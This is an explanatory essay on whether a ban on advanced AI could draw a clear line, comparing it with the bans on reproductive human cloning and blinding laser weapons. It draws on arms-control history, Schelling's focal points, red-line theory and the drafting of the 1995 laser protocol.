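# Bright lines for banning AI, compared with the bans on human cloning and blinding lasers

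## The argument and the terms it uses

In law and policy, a bright line is a boundary that lets different observers agree, case by case, on what a rule forbids. People who want governments to stop the development of dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) often point to two older prohibitions. One covers reproductive human cloning, the creation of a child who is a genetic copy of another person. The other is a 1995 treaty against lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently. When someone says that nobody can stop AI, they usually answer that societies gave up both of these technologies. Critics of the comparison reply that each ban covered something discrete and recognizable, while AI improves by degrees and has no comparable line.

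### The exchange, step by step

The claim that nobody can stop a technology is older than today's AI. Dave Karpf's essay *the myth of technological inevitability* (2024) quotes Andy Grove of the chipmaker Intel, who said in 1998: "Technological change and its effects are inevitable. Stopping them is not an option." Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, holds the same view of AI. Luke Drago, who disagrees, quotes its argument that the choice between tools that assist workers and agents that replace them is false, because the agents "will inevitably be created". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, called for a ban on superintelligence, and *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), an article in the magazine Mindplex, dismissed the proposal as futile.

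The claim that technology follows a fixed path whatever people decide often appears with a weaker one, that no single company or country can change the outcome by holding back, because a rival will go ahead. Karpf attributes the weaker claim to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and some campaigners for a ban accept it too. PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, the strategy page of a group that wants a global halt to the most advanced AI development, concedes that no company or country is likely to pause alone and concludes that the pause has to be international. The weaker claim is therefore an argument against acting alone, and only the claim of a fixed path would rule out a treaty.

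Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent debates about AI's future are best understood as philosophical disagreements about the history of technological change, and much less about the technologies themselves. That would explain why the next step in the argument consists almost entirely of precedents.

Katja Grace (2022) gives the fullest list in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She names about ten areas where she guesses that concerns about safety or ethics have made research or uptake far slower than it could be. They include nuclear energy, geoengineering, human cloning and trials of strep A vaccines. US regulators barred human trials of these vaccines for about three decades, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace finds human reproductive technology notable because countries barely pursue it, even though it could make them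 more competitive and, as far as she knows, they never explicitly agreed to abstain.

Cloning is also a relevant example because people called it inevitable, as they do AI. After scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, the physicist Richard Seed announced that he would clone a human being. "If I don't do it, someone else will," he wrote in *Wired* in 1998. A *Wired* cover story of February 2001 predicted a human clone within twelve months. Karpf, who reviewed the magazine's archive, notes that this did not happen. A columnist in The Guardian goes further, writing that no one has reproduced a human by cloning even though it has been technically possible for over a decade.

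These two accounts don't fit together perfectly. If cloning a person was easy, the absence of human clones is evidence of real restraint, but if it was hard, biology is part of the explanation. Karpf himself recalls that Dolly took 277 attempts. He also stresses President Clinton's moratorium on federal funding and the ordinary university rules that would have ended the careers of everyone in a rogue laboratory. Such restrictions have less effect on private companies that pay for their own AI research. The failed prediction shows that confident claims of inevitability can be wrong, but not that AI would be as easy to stop as human cloning.

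PauseAI argues that governments banned blinding laser weapons and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, by treaty, and can therefore ban superhuman AI the same way. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, signed by more than 200 prominent figures, cites the 2005 United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning alongside the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons. A red line here is an AI behavior or use that its proponents want forbidden without exception. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, argued more generally that society had already "hit pause" on other potentially catastrophic technologies. The essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* lists one way a very long halt could come about, which is that governments might write a pause into law out of fear, much as people now fear human cloning.

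Not all the precedents offered are bans. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives examples ranging from uranium enrichment to the licensing exams that every US state requires of hairdressers. Licensing hairdressers is evidence that governments can supervise an activity, which is much less than ending one. The bans on human cloning and blinding lasers are a better test because they aimed to prevent cloning altogether and to stop any army from using the lasers. Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre write in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the laser ban "has worked remarkably well to date".

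Lamberth and Scharre also state the reply most clearly. They write that AI is a general-purpose technology akin to electricity or the internal combustion engine, not "a discrete weapon" like the blinding laser. They add that its definition is fuzzy, so "No AI" lacks the clarity of "no gas". In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Lena Trabucco, a scholar at the University of Copenhagen's Centre for Military Studies, draws nearly the same contrast between chemical agents, which states could clearly identify and ban, and AI, which is a suite of technologies with both civilian and military uses.

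These authors are writing about armies. Dean Ball, who helped draft the US government's AI Action Plan, applies the same point to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence*, a late-2025 debate on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, Ball asks listeners to imagine a system that has largely solved mathematics, speeds up several sciences and is better than any human at coding and legal reasoning. He expects such a system by about 2030 and doesn't think it would necessarily be dangerous, but a law against superintelligence might well forbid it. He says a ban would in practice mean picking a future product in a series, "GPT N plus 2", and deciding that it is too frightening.

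The reply depends on the claims that the older bans held because their objects were discrete and recognizable, and that nothing in AI is like that. Both claims can be doubted, and CNAS raises some of the doubts. States could easily define a submarine, but their limits on submarine warfare collapsed anyway. A pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century would have been as hopeless as "no AI" today, but states did single out particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets and poison gas, and restrained some of them. Whether states can find something to ban in a technology therefore depends partly on where they look.

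Skeptics also object to the comparison because AI offers far more potential profit than cloning ever did, and because people can copy a model cheaply once it exists. These objections concern motive and enforcement, so they would stand even if there were a perfectly sharp line for banning AI.

### Discrete and recognizable

The reply conflates two properties. An object is *discrete* if few cases lie near its boundary, and *recognizable* if an observer can tell which side of the boundary a case falls on.

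Decaffeinated coffee is discrete without being recognizable. Nearly every cup in a café is either decaf or regular, with a wide gap in caffeine between the two, but a customer can't tell them apart by looking. The height limit for a fairground ride is recognizable but not discrete. Children come in every height, and on a busy day many are within a centimeter or two of the limit, but the attendant can check each child against a mark on a board.

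Recognition can fail because the facts are hidden or because the words are vague. With the coffee, the words are clear but the facts are hidden. If the fairground's rule said "tall children only", everyone could see the children's heights, but the attendant and the parents would still argue about those in the middle, because "tall" is vague. A specific minimum height would avoid this. The number is somewhat arbitrary, since a child just under it is hardly less safe than one just over it, but everyone can apply it in the same way.

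A ban on AI faces both problems. "No AI" is vague, and compliance would be hard to verify even if the definition were clear. Solving one problem would not solve the other. Lamberth and Scharre treat verification as a separate obstacle. They point out that a "smart" bomb may look identical to a "dumb" one, and that where the difference lies in software, a state could install an update after the inspectors had left. Trabucco also lists the lack of an agreed definition separately from the difficulty of verification. She notes that inspectors could count chemical stockpiles and watch their destruction, but algorithms leave few physical traces.

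When a law cannot measure a danger directly, it can regulate a measurable proxy instead. Several Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missiles because other states could observe missiles far more easily than they could tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. The CNAS paper suggests that states worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could similarly ban all small armed drones, whether or not they are autonomous. Such a rule also forbids some harmless cases.

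A bright line must, by definition, be recognizable. Discrete cases help, because few fall near the boundary, which leaves few close calls and little temptation to creep up to it. But they aren't required, since the fairground height board draws a usable line through many nearly identical cases. So AI's gradual improvement doesn't rule out a bright line. It does suggest that any line will have very similar systems on either side, and that someone will have to defend its exact placement.

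### Frontier models, training compute and evaluations

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is a large neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers, first so that the network predicts enormous amounts of text and other data, and then so that it does well on chosen tasks. The resulting model can translate, write software and answer questions about biology, all in a single system. "Frontier" describes how a model ranks against others rather than how it is built, so an unchanged model can be at the frontier one year and unremarkable the next because better ones have appeared.

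*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. For the main text-prediction phase of a standard language model, engineers often estimate the total as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training text. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter for each token when the network makes its prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is a running total, like the distance on a car's odometer. Chip makers quote operations *per second*, which is a speed. Work that the model does later, when people use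 it, doesn't count towards training compute.

Totals of that size require large physical infrastructure. *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, another page on the *If Anyone Builds It* site, points out that a cutting-edge AI currently takes an extraordinary number of specialized chips and a huge supply of electricity. It also acknowledges that better chips and algorithms might one day make meaningful AI development possible on a consumer laptop.

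A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do. Evaluators choose tasks that represent the ability they want to measure, such as finding security flaws in software. They set the conditions, including which tools the model may use and how many attempts it gets. Then they run the model, and a program or human experts grade its answers. The result is usually a score, such as the share of tasks solved. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluators failed to draw it out.

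The talk of "degrees" comes from scores like these. Tegmark told Ball that GPT-4 was 27% of the way to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the general abilities of a human) and GPT-5 was 57%, by a definition he had worked on with colleagues. A law or company policy can still set a *capability threshold*, a stated level of ability on a scale at which a developer must add safeguards or halt. Ball, who opposes a ban, said that if the people worried about extinction could turn their worry into a credible test with an agreed pass mark, AI companies would probably run it without a law requiring it.

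### Five candidate lines

Proposals for restricting AI place the boundary in five different spots.

- *The system itself.* The rule forbids anyone to build superintelligence, AI that would surpass humans in nearly all cognitive work. The Future of Life Institute asked for this in October 2025, in a statement it announced under the title *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and strong public support for it.
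- *Its capability level.* The rule takes effect when a model reaches a stated level of a particular ability, as an evaluation measures it.
- *Its training compute.* The rule caps the number of operations that anyone may spend on training a model. Compute serves here as a proxy for ability.
- *Its behavior.* The rule concerns what a system does, whatever goes on inside it. The CNAS authors give the example of states agreeing on how uncrewed naval vessels should act near other ships, with each navy free to program the behavior as it likes.
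- *Its use.* The rule forbids people to employ AI for a named purpose, such as a particular role in the command of nuclear weapons.

The same model can fall under one of these rules and not the others. Suppose a company trains a model that turns out to be good at breaking into computer networks. A compute cap would apply before anyone knew about this ability, provided the training run was large enough. A capability threshold would apply once testers had found the ability, even if the model never attacked anything outside the test. A rule about behavior would apply if the model broke into a network without being told to, and a rule about use would apply if a customer used it to break into a hospital's computers. A ban on superintelligence might never apply, because the model could still be worse than most people at many other tasks.

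## Why clear prohibitions are easier to keep

None of these five boundaries would last long unless each government and company expected the others to respect it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explains how rivals come to share this expectation and why some boundaries make that much easier than others.

### Focal points

Schelling describes a couple who lose each other in a department store. Each wants to go wherever the other will go, but neither can ask. If a sign tells lost shoppers to meet at the information booth, both will go there, even if the booth suits neither of them, because each knows that the other can read the sign too. The booth is a *focal point*, a solution that people choose without negotiating because it stands out to all of them.

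Schelling's main wartime example is poison gas. All the major powers had stocks of it in the Second World War, but they almost never used it on one another's troops. Schelling calls this agreement largely tacit. They could instead have allowed gas only against soldiers, only by defenders or only after a warning, and he thinks some of these limits might have made sense. But enemies who can't talk would all have to guess the same answers about how much gas was allowed, where and under what circumstances, and a rule of "no gas" avoids those questions.

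Britain's plans suggest that a partial limit on gas would soon have led to disputes. According to CNAS, if Germany invaded, Britain meant to gas the occupied ports, where the dockworkers had no protection. Under a rule that allowed gas only against soldiers, Britain could have justified the attack by calling the port a military target, and Germany could have objected that the dockworkers were civilians.

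Schelling concludes from cases like these that when rivals can't communicate fully, the terms of their agreement have to differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. In the Korean War, the combatants kept to a line between atomic weapons and all others. He thinks a limit on the size of atomic bombs would have been much harder to keep.

Clear limits are easier to keep because of what each side expects to happen after a concession. A negotiator who has demanded 60 percent and comes down to 50 can hold there. If he comes down to 49, the other side will assume that he will keep conceding. Similarly, retreating troops can make a stand at a river because both armies see it as the obvious place to stop. One percentage point or a few hundred meters of riverbank matters very little in itself, but once one side has passed the obvious stopping place, neither side knows where the next one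 is.

Small violations can erode a prohibition because each one is too minor to be worth punishing. Suppose each violation harms a government by 1 unit, while punishing it would harm the government by 10, through lost trade or risk of war. The government ignores each violation because punishment would do more harm, and after twenty violations it has lost 20 units. It would have done better to threaten a full response to the first one, but only if its rival believed the threat. The rival might believe it if the first violation crosses a conspicuous boundary, since crossing it suggests that more will follow. The threat is harder to believe partway along a smooth scale, where a full response to one more small step looks absurd.

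Schelling's argument does not rule out numerical limits. A round number or a precedent can stand out from its neighbors even where nothing in the underlying quantity changes at that point. Fifty percent is one example, and another is the 38th parallel, which became a powerful focus for a stalemate in Korea. Schelling writes that a car salesman whose "rock-bottom" price is $2,507.63 is practically pleading to lose the $7.63, which would leave a round $2,500. When governments argued over who should pay for the United Nations relief agency of the 1940s, they considered a great variety of formulas and settled on 1 percent of gross national product.

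His strict requirement also applies to tacit or haphazard bargaining. He thinks focal points matter in open negotiation too, but less. Governments drafting a treaty can write down an exact limit instead of guessing it, but they still need some reason to defend it later, when one of them exceeds it slightly or proposes to raise it a little.

### How rivals exploit a weak line

In diplomacy, a red line is a limit that one state threatens to enforce against another. Political scientists have mostly explained crises between states as contests to show who is more willing to fight. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) instead describes them as a search for gaps in red lines. The challenger looks for a *fait accompli*, a gain it can take that leaves the defender to accept the loss or escalate. The defender sets red lines to deter this.

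In Altman's theory, four kinds of gray area make a red line especially vulnerable. The line can be arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable. Suppose one country wants to keep another from building a nuclear bomb. A cap of 1,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, would be arbitrary, because 1,100 are hardly more dangerous. A ban on "significant enrichment" would be imprecise. A ban on enrichment alone would be incomplete, because a country can also make a bomb from plutonium. A ban on thinking about warhead designs would be unverifiable.

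Altman tested the theory on the Berlin Blockade of 1948–1949 and the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, using declassified documents, and on every seizure of territory by fait accompli since 1918. In both crises, he found that states tried to take as much as they could without crossing the line of openly firing on the other side. Two-thirds of the seizures targeted a gray area, either an island between two countries' main territories or a stretch of border whose position was ambiguous.

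That figure fits the theory, though ambiguity may not be the whole cause, because unclear ownership also gives a state a reason to think the land is rightfully its own. Repeated small grabs by one state from the same neighbor are also rare in that record. The territorial evidence therefore better supports the claim that gaps in a line encourage a sudden grab than the claim that rivals erode it gradually.

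A line without any of these weaknesses can still fail, because a rival may know where the line is and have no motive to stay behind it. In *When Redlines Fail*, written as Russian troops massed on Ukraine's border, Altman and Powers (2022) warn that an adversary can ignore a red line.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers draw a related distinction between rules and standards. A sign at a small bridge might read "no vehicles over 10 tonnes", which is a rule, or "no vehicles too heavy for this bridge", which is a standard. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes them by timing. Lawmakers work out the content of a rule before anyone acts, while a judge or official works out the content of a standard afterwards. A rule therefore takes more effort to write, and a standard takes more effort to apply. Rules tend to be worth the extra effort when the same situation comes up often.

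The weakness of rules is that they fit the danger poorly. The 10-tonne rule is *over-inclusive* because it bans an 11-tonne truck that spreads its load over enough axles to cross safely. It is also *under-inclusive* because it allows a 9-tonne truck with nearly all its weight on one axle. The standard avoids both faults if an engineer is at the bridge to apply it. Without an engineer, each driver decides whether his own truck is too heavy.

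Rival states usually have no court that they all trust to decide hard cases quickly, so they have a reason to prefer a clear rule even when it fits badly. But they can also become attached to a line because it is easy to check. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, argues that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb concentrated too much on finding a red line. He compares this to American arms control debates during the Cold War, which focused on the balance of forces and treaty loopholes but neglected the Soviet goals that would determine whether either mattered.

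### What made arms control succeed

Scharre and Lamberth's CNAS paper is the fullest comparison of past bans made with AI in mind. They examined whether states had restrained their behavior in cases ranging from ancient rules against poisoned arrows to modern treaties on cluster munitions. They count partial success as success, because almost every agreement has had some violators. Their findings are historical judgments rather than the results of a statistical test.

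They group the explanations under two headings. *Desirability* is whether states want the restraint, which depends on a weapon's military value weighed against how horrible it seems because of the injuries it causes, the civilians it kills or the instability it creates. *Feasibility* is whether states could keep the agreement, which depends on whether they are clear about what is forbidden, whether they can comply, whether they can verify that others comply, and how many states have to take part. Earlier agreements on similar weapons also help. They treat clarity only as a matter of feasibility, where they call it essential, and say that military value matters most to whether states want a ban at all.

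The two headings build on earlier lists by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof. Watts studied what makes weapons hard to regulate and lists six factors. Crootof studied outright bans and lists eight. Two are nearly the same on both lists, which leaves twelve distinct factors.

| Factor | Listed by | Effect on a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Military effectiveness | Both | Harder |
| Public campaigns and notoriety | Both | Easier, though Crootof thinks this is far from decisive |
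| Novelty | Watts | Mixed record |
| Wide deployment in armies | Watts | Harder |
| Wounds that military medicine can already treat | Watts | Harder |
| Disruption of the social or military order | Watts | Powerful states try to ban the weapon but rarely succeed |
| Unnecessary suffering | Crootof | Easier |
| Inability to spare civilians | Crootof | Easier |
| Being the only means to some goal | Crootof | Harder |
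| A narrow ban with a clear definition | Crootof | Easier |
| An existing treaty or regulation | Crootof | Easier, unless the weapon has since become more useful |
| How many states join, and which | Crootof | Easier if the makers and users of the weapon join |

A clear, narrow scope is one of twelve factors on the list. The factors may not matter equally, and Watts and Crootof agree that effectiveness probably matters most.

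### Low value as a rival explanation

The low value of what the older bans prohibited may explain both their clear wording and states' compliance, in which case the wording itself might have contributed nothing. States can ban a nearly useless weapon in one sentence because none of them needs an exception. If the weapon is useful, each state bargains for the uses it wants to keep, and the text grows complicated.

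In 1923, negotiators drafted the Hague Rules of Air Warfare. They wanted to protect civilians, but the refineries, factories and railway stations that air forces wanted to bomb were in cities. Because these targets were valuable, the rules became convoluted. They prohibited bombing a target if aircraft could not hit it without bombing civilians indiscriminately, but applied a looser test near the front line. States never adopted the rules.

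Clear bans on weapons that armies badly wanted can help separate the two explanations. The best-known case is the crossbow. Pope Urban II banned its use against Christians in 1097, and Pope Innocent II repeated the ban in 1139. The ban was clear, since nobody had trouble recognizing a crossbow. But the weapon let a commoner with a little training kill an armored knight, and by the end of the twelfth century it was in widespread use. Scharre and Lamberth call the ban a total failure.

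The 1899 Hague declaration on gas failed partly because it was incomplete, one of the weaknesses in Altman's theory. It covered only gas delivered by projectile. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops carried 5,730 canisters of chlorine to the front and opened them by hand, and Germany then argued that it had broken no rule. The wording gave that argument some support. But Germany had already fired thousands of shells filled with chemical irritants, which hadn't worked, and both sides were soon firing gas from artillery without pretending to comply. Closing the canister loophole would probably have changed little while generals still hoped that gas might break the stalemate.

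The limits on submarine warfare failed for another reason. Maritime law let warships attack enemy warships without warning, but before sinking a merchant ship they had to warn it and provide for the crew's safety. These rules were clear but hard for submarines to follow, because submarines depend on stealth and have no room for survivors. German captains mostly followed the rules at first. But Britain armed its merchant ships and told their crews to treat any approaching submarine as hostile, which made surfacing to give a warning extremely dangerous and blurred the difference between merchant ships and warships. After two years of escalation and partial retreats, Germany declared unrestricted submarine warfare in January 1917. CNAS suggests that a complete ban on submarines might have worked better, but that is speculation. Russia had proposed one in 1899, and the other delegates voted it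 down.

Treaties banned gas in both world wars, but armies held back from using it only in the second. By then the ban was clearer and gas looked less useful, so the comparison can't show which change mattered more. The 1925 Geneva Protocol covered poisonous gases in general, which closed the earlier ban's gap for gas released from canisters. Scharre and Lamberth think the key difference was that everyone knew by the Second World War that gas would not change the outcome. It had killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1 percent of the dead.

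A comparison within the Second World War better supports the case for clarity. Britain and Germany both tried at first to avoid bombing each other's civilians. On the night of August 24, 1940, German crews got lost and bombed central London. Britain bombed Berlin in response, Hitler launched the Blitz, and the restraint ended. Even then, neither country used gas on the other's cities, although civilians lacked soldiers' protective equipment and would have been highly vulnerable. It is hard to attribute this to gas being useless against cities. Schelling's explanation fits better: "only military targets" was a matter of degree that one navigation error could upset, while the first use of gas would have been an unmistakable decision to escalate.

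Even here the two cases differ in more than clarity. Commanders didn't know that bombing cities would achieve little. The head of the Royal Air Force had claimed that bombing's effect on morale was twenty times its material effect. Bombers were also attacking permitted targets every night, so accidents were likely, whereas gas stayed in storage under central control. That last advantage comes from banning a weapon completely, and a limit on its use would not have provided it, however clearly worded.

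If bans hold because the weapons have little military value, a vague ban could also hold when few armies want the weapon. The closest example is the St. Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which European powers banned exploding or inflammable projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Armies now routinely ignore that precise limit, using lighter tracer rounds, rifle grenades and exploding bullets designed for use against equipment. But they have generally respected the much looser principle behind it, that nobody should make a bullet to explode inside a person's body, presumably because such bullets offer little that ordinary ones don't.

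Several other agreements held with texts that were complicated but not vague. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions forbid the weapons "under any circumstances" and put the exceptions into the definitions. The missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union had long, intricate rules, but only two parties had to follow them, and in peacetime. The same two countries also refrained from pursuing antisatellite weapons and neutron bombs, though no formal agreement required it. Japan's rulers all but gave up guns for 250 years without outlawing them. Scharre and Lamberth count this among the most successful weapons restrictions ever, but they also explain that Japan had almost no battles in which guns would have been useful. Some of the successes on their list may therefore reflect a lack of need for the weapon rather than the power of a ban.

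Clarity seems to help states keep a restraint they already want, especially when a single mistake could start a spiral of retaliation. It has not been enough to make them give up something they expect to win with. No vague ban in these cases stopped armies from using a weapon they were eager to use, so the record gives no reason to think a ban on AI could work without a clear line.

### Questions to ask of any line

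The mechanisms and cases above suggest six questions for the bans on blinding lasers and human cloning, and for each proposed line for AI.

1. Is the forbidden object discrete, with few cases near the boundary?
2. Can outsiders recognize it? A line that only the developer can see leaves every rival guessing.
3. Can they recognize it before the harm? Armies could wait for the first gas attack and then retaliate, because one attack would not end the war. That approach fails if the first violation is itself the catastrophe.
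4. Can someone approach it in small steps? If so, there has to be some reason to stop at this point and not slightly further on.
5. Does the line track the danger? The 1899 declaration missed gas from canisters, and the 400-gram limit catches ammunition that few people object to.
6. What wanted activity does it forbid? The more that states or companies would have to give up, the more exceptions they will demand and the more they stand to gain by cheating.

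## How the ban on blinding lasers draws its line

The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) has four short articles. Lawyers call it Protocol IV because it is the fourth set of rules attached to a 1980 convention on especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons. Article 1 forbids states to use laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, or to transfer them to anyone. Article 2 requires precautions against blinding people with other lasers. Article 3 exempts blinding that happens as a side effect, and Article 4 defines blindness. None of the articles mentions a laser's power, wavelength or range.

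### No natural dividing line

Armies have used lasers since the 1960s to measure the distance to a target, and later also to guide bombs and missiles. Many of these lasers can blind. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996) explains that light with a wavelength of roughly 400 to 1,400 nanometers passes easily through the front of the eye and reaches the retina. The rangefinder on the US Army's M1 tank, at 1,064 nanometers, and the Dazer, a prototype American laser weapon, at 755 nanometers, both worked within that band. Experts whom the Red Cross consulted said that a laser able to destroy an electronic sensor has about the same energy and wavelength as one that damages eyes.

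A *dazzler* is a laser meant to overwhelm sight temporarily without lasting injury. Whether it stays harmless depends partly on distance, because a laser beam spreads as it travels. Far from the source, the width of the beam is proportional to the distance, so its area grows with the square of the distance. The irradiance *E*, which is the power landing on each unit of area, is then roughly

$$E \approx \frac{4P}{\pi\theta^2 r^2}$$

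where *P* is the power of the beam, *θ* the angle at which it spreads, in radians, and *r* the distance.

If a dazzler's beam spreads by 0.005 radians, it is 1.5 meters wide at 300 meters and 25 centimeters wide at 50 meters. At 50 meters, the same power passes through a circle one-sixth as wide, so each square centimeter receives (300/50)² = 36 times as much. If lasting injury began at 25 times the irradiance at 300 meters, the device would dazzle a soldier at that distance and injure anyone closer than 60 meters. This calculation leaves out the beam's initial width and absorption by the air, but neither would create a sudden boundary between dazzling and blinding.

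Real lasers show the same overlap. A US Navy panel found in 1988 that existing lasers could damage eyes up to a few miles away and dazzle from farther off, according to The Black Vault's *Report Naval Research Advisory Committee Panel Laser Eye Protection April 1988*. Some newer dazzlers measure the distance to a person and adjust their power to match. One is the Glare Recoil, whose maker announced in 2018 that the US Marine Corps would buy 1,653 units, according to LaserPointerSafety.com's page *Laser blinding weapons*.

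Blinding lasers are therefore not a discrete class of object, at least as physical devices, contrary to the common reply that the older bans covered discrete objects. The negotiators could still have set a numerical limit, such as a maximum irradiance at a given distance. A low limit would have banned the rangefinders on their own tanks, while a high one would have allowed weapons that blind from slightly closer. According to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), an account of the talks by a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), nobody proposed describing the weapon's technical characteristics. The treaty instead draws its line using a test of the weapon's purpose and a numerical medical threshold.

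### The purpose test in Article 1

A *purpose test* is a legal test based on what a thing's makers designed it to do, whatever else it can do. It suited the negotiators because their armies wanted to keep nearly every laser they owned. A rangefinder may be able to blind, but its makers designed it to measure distance, so Article 1 allows it. Article 1 also allows dazzlers if their designers intend only a temporary effect.

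The hardest word to settle was "specifically". The French delegation took it to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any blinding weapon with a second function. The British preferred "primarily". The Americans, who had proposed the word, said it was enough for blinding to be one of a weapon's functions. The ICRC argued that a ban shouldn't depend on an ambiguous word that translators would struggle with, and it urged the delegates to write the American reading into the text. They did, and the article covers weapons designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

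The article protects only "unenhanced vision", which means the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. The US delegation wanted this phrase so that armies could keep using lasers against optical equipment such as gunsights and cameras.

The protocol also doesn't cover lasers designed to kill people, as Just Security's *Is it Really Better to be Dead than Blind?* points out. In 2014 the US Navy put a laser that burns aircraft and small boats aboard the USS Ponce. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), Rebecca Crootof calls the distinction between blinding and killing "morally bizarre", though explainable. A follow-up essay, Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, objects that banning a particular technology ties the law to the science of the time, and argues that the law should regulate effects instead. The ICRC had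 proposed regulating an effect by banning blinding as a method of warfare, but several governments refused because they didn't want to forbid an effect without naming the weapon.

The main weakness of a purpose test is that outsiders have to find out what the designers intended. Sellers sometimes state the purpose themselves. In 1995, for example, the Chinese company Norinco was marketing a "Portable Laser Disturber" and stated in its sales leaflet that one major application was to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers.

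The American Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which soldiers would have mounted on an M16 rifle, was a harder case. Human Rights Watch, which campaigned for the ban, cited a US Army statement that the weapon could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet. The Pentagon maintained that the weapon's purpose was to find and destroy enemy optical systems. Peters, who represented Human Rights Watch at the negotiations, calls such reasoning disingenuous because she believes the weapon's function was to blind. An inspector who took the device apart would have learned its power and wavelength, but these would not have settled the dispute over its purpose.

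A government's own lawyers are better placed to judge whether a weapon was designed to blind, because they can read the design documents and the army's list of requirements. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to check whether each new weapon would be legal. Lawyers can answer the design question during that review, before anyone builds the weapon, but their answer is only as reliable as the government they work for.

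### Side effects and optical equipment

Article 2 began as a broader rule against using any laser to blind people. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder would face war crimes charges. Germany replied that governments should worry more about the victims of blinding than about possible war criminals. It suggested forbidding only orders to blind, but China objected that this would not cover soldiers who blinded people on their own initiative.

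The final wording requires states to take "all feasible precautions" to avoid permanent blindness, including training their forces. This is a standard rather than a rule, since it leaves open how much precaution is enough. Doswald-Beck reads it as forbidding commanders to order soldiers to blind anyone, even with a laser designed for another purpose. Some delegates said informally that the precautions could include switching to eye-safe rangefinders.

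Article 3 exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use. Late in the talks, on the evening of October 3, a few delegations added that this includes lasers used against optical equipment. The addition makes sense for a camera, because a laser can destroy its sensor with no one's eye behind the lens. But when a laser is aimed at binoculars, the beam passes through them, grows more intense and reaches the eye without destroying the binoculars.

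Doswald-Beck argues that blinding someone through binoculars is deliberate and direct, so Article 3 can't excuse it. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, concludes that the letter of the law forbids only lasers used against the naked eye. Doswald-Beck's reading fits the word "incidental" better, but an army with an anti-optics laser would probably adopt Arkin's. The people watching that army through magnifying optics are often the ones it most wants to stop.

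### The medical number

Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling loss of vision. It sets the threshold at visual acuity below 20/200 on the Snellen eye chart with both eyes open. Someone with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet away to see what a person with normal sight can see from 200 feet.

Visual acuity doesn't measure laser injuries well. John Marshall, a specialist in the effects of lasers on the eye, told delegates that acuity measures blur, which is useful for cataracts, but lasers destroy parts of the retina. The Snellen scale of acuity also doesn't measure how much of the field of vision a person has lost. He recommended describing what the victim can no longer do. Some delegations insisted on a figure so that governments could tell whether someone had violated the treaty, and one added that its weapons designers needed it.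 The United States had proposed 20/400, but the conference settled on 20/200 on the Snellen scale, the only scale with international recognition.

Article 4 defines permanent blindness by vision with both eyes together, so losing sight in only one eye may not qualify. Ratnasabapathy (1995), in *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*, describes an American soldier in the 1991 Gulf War who was holding a rangefinder to his left eye when a flash from an Iraqi bunker blinded him. If his right eye still worked normally, his injury would not meet the definition.

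The exact cutoff probably matters less than this gap. Range, aim and where the victim is looking all vary in battle, so nobody could reliably design a laser to leave people with 20/180 vision rather than 20/220. A weapon that destroys the center of the retina in both eyes will leave its victims with vision far below the limit. The number therefore works like the fairground height mark, with the added advantage that designers can't easily build a weapon that stays just within the limit.

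### From science fiction to a treaty

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Arkin. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare it illegal to use lasers against people. A few states interested in the weapons objected, and most others thought the weapons were science fiction. US Army lawyers concluded in 1988 that blinding an enemy soldier with a laser was lawful. In their memo, which the ICRC reproduces in its casebook, they cited the failure of Sweden's proposals as a sign that other countries didn't want a ban.

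The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. The experts studied the lasers and the injuries, and compared blindness with other war wounds because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blind than dead. They disagreed about whether existing law forbade the weapons, but the vast majority wanted a specific rule.

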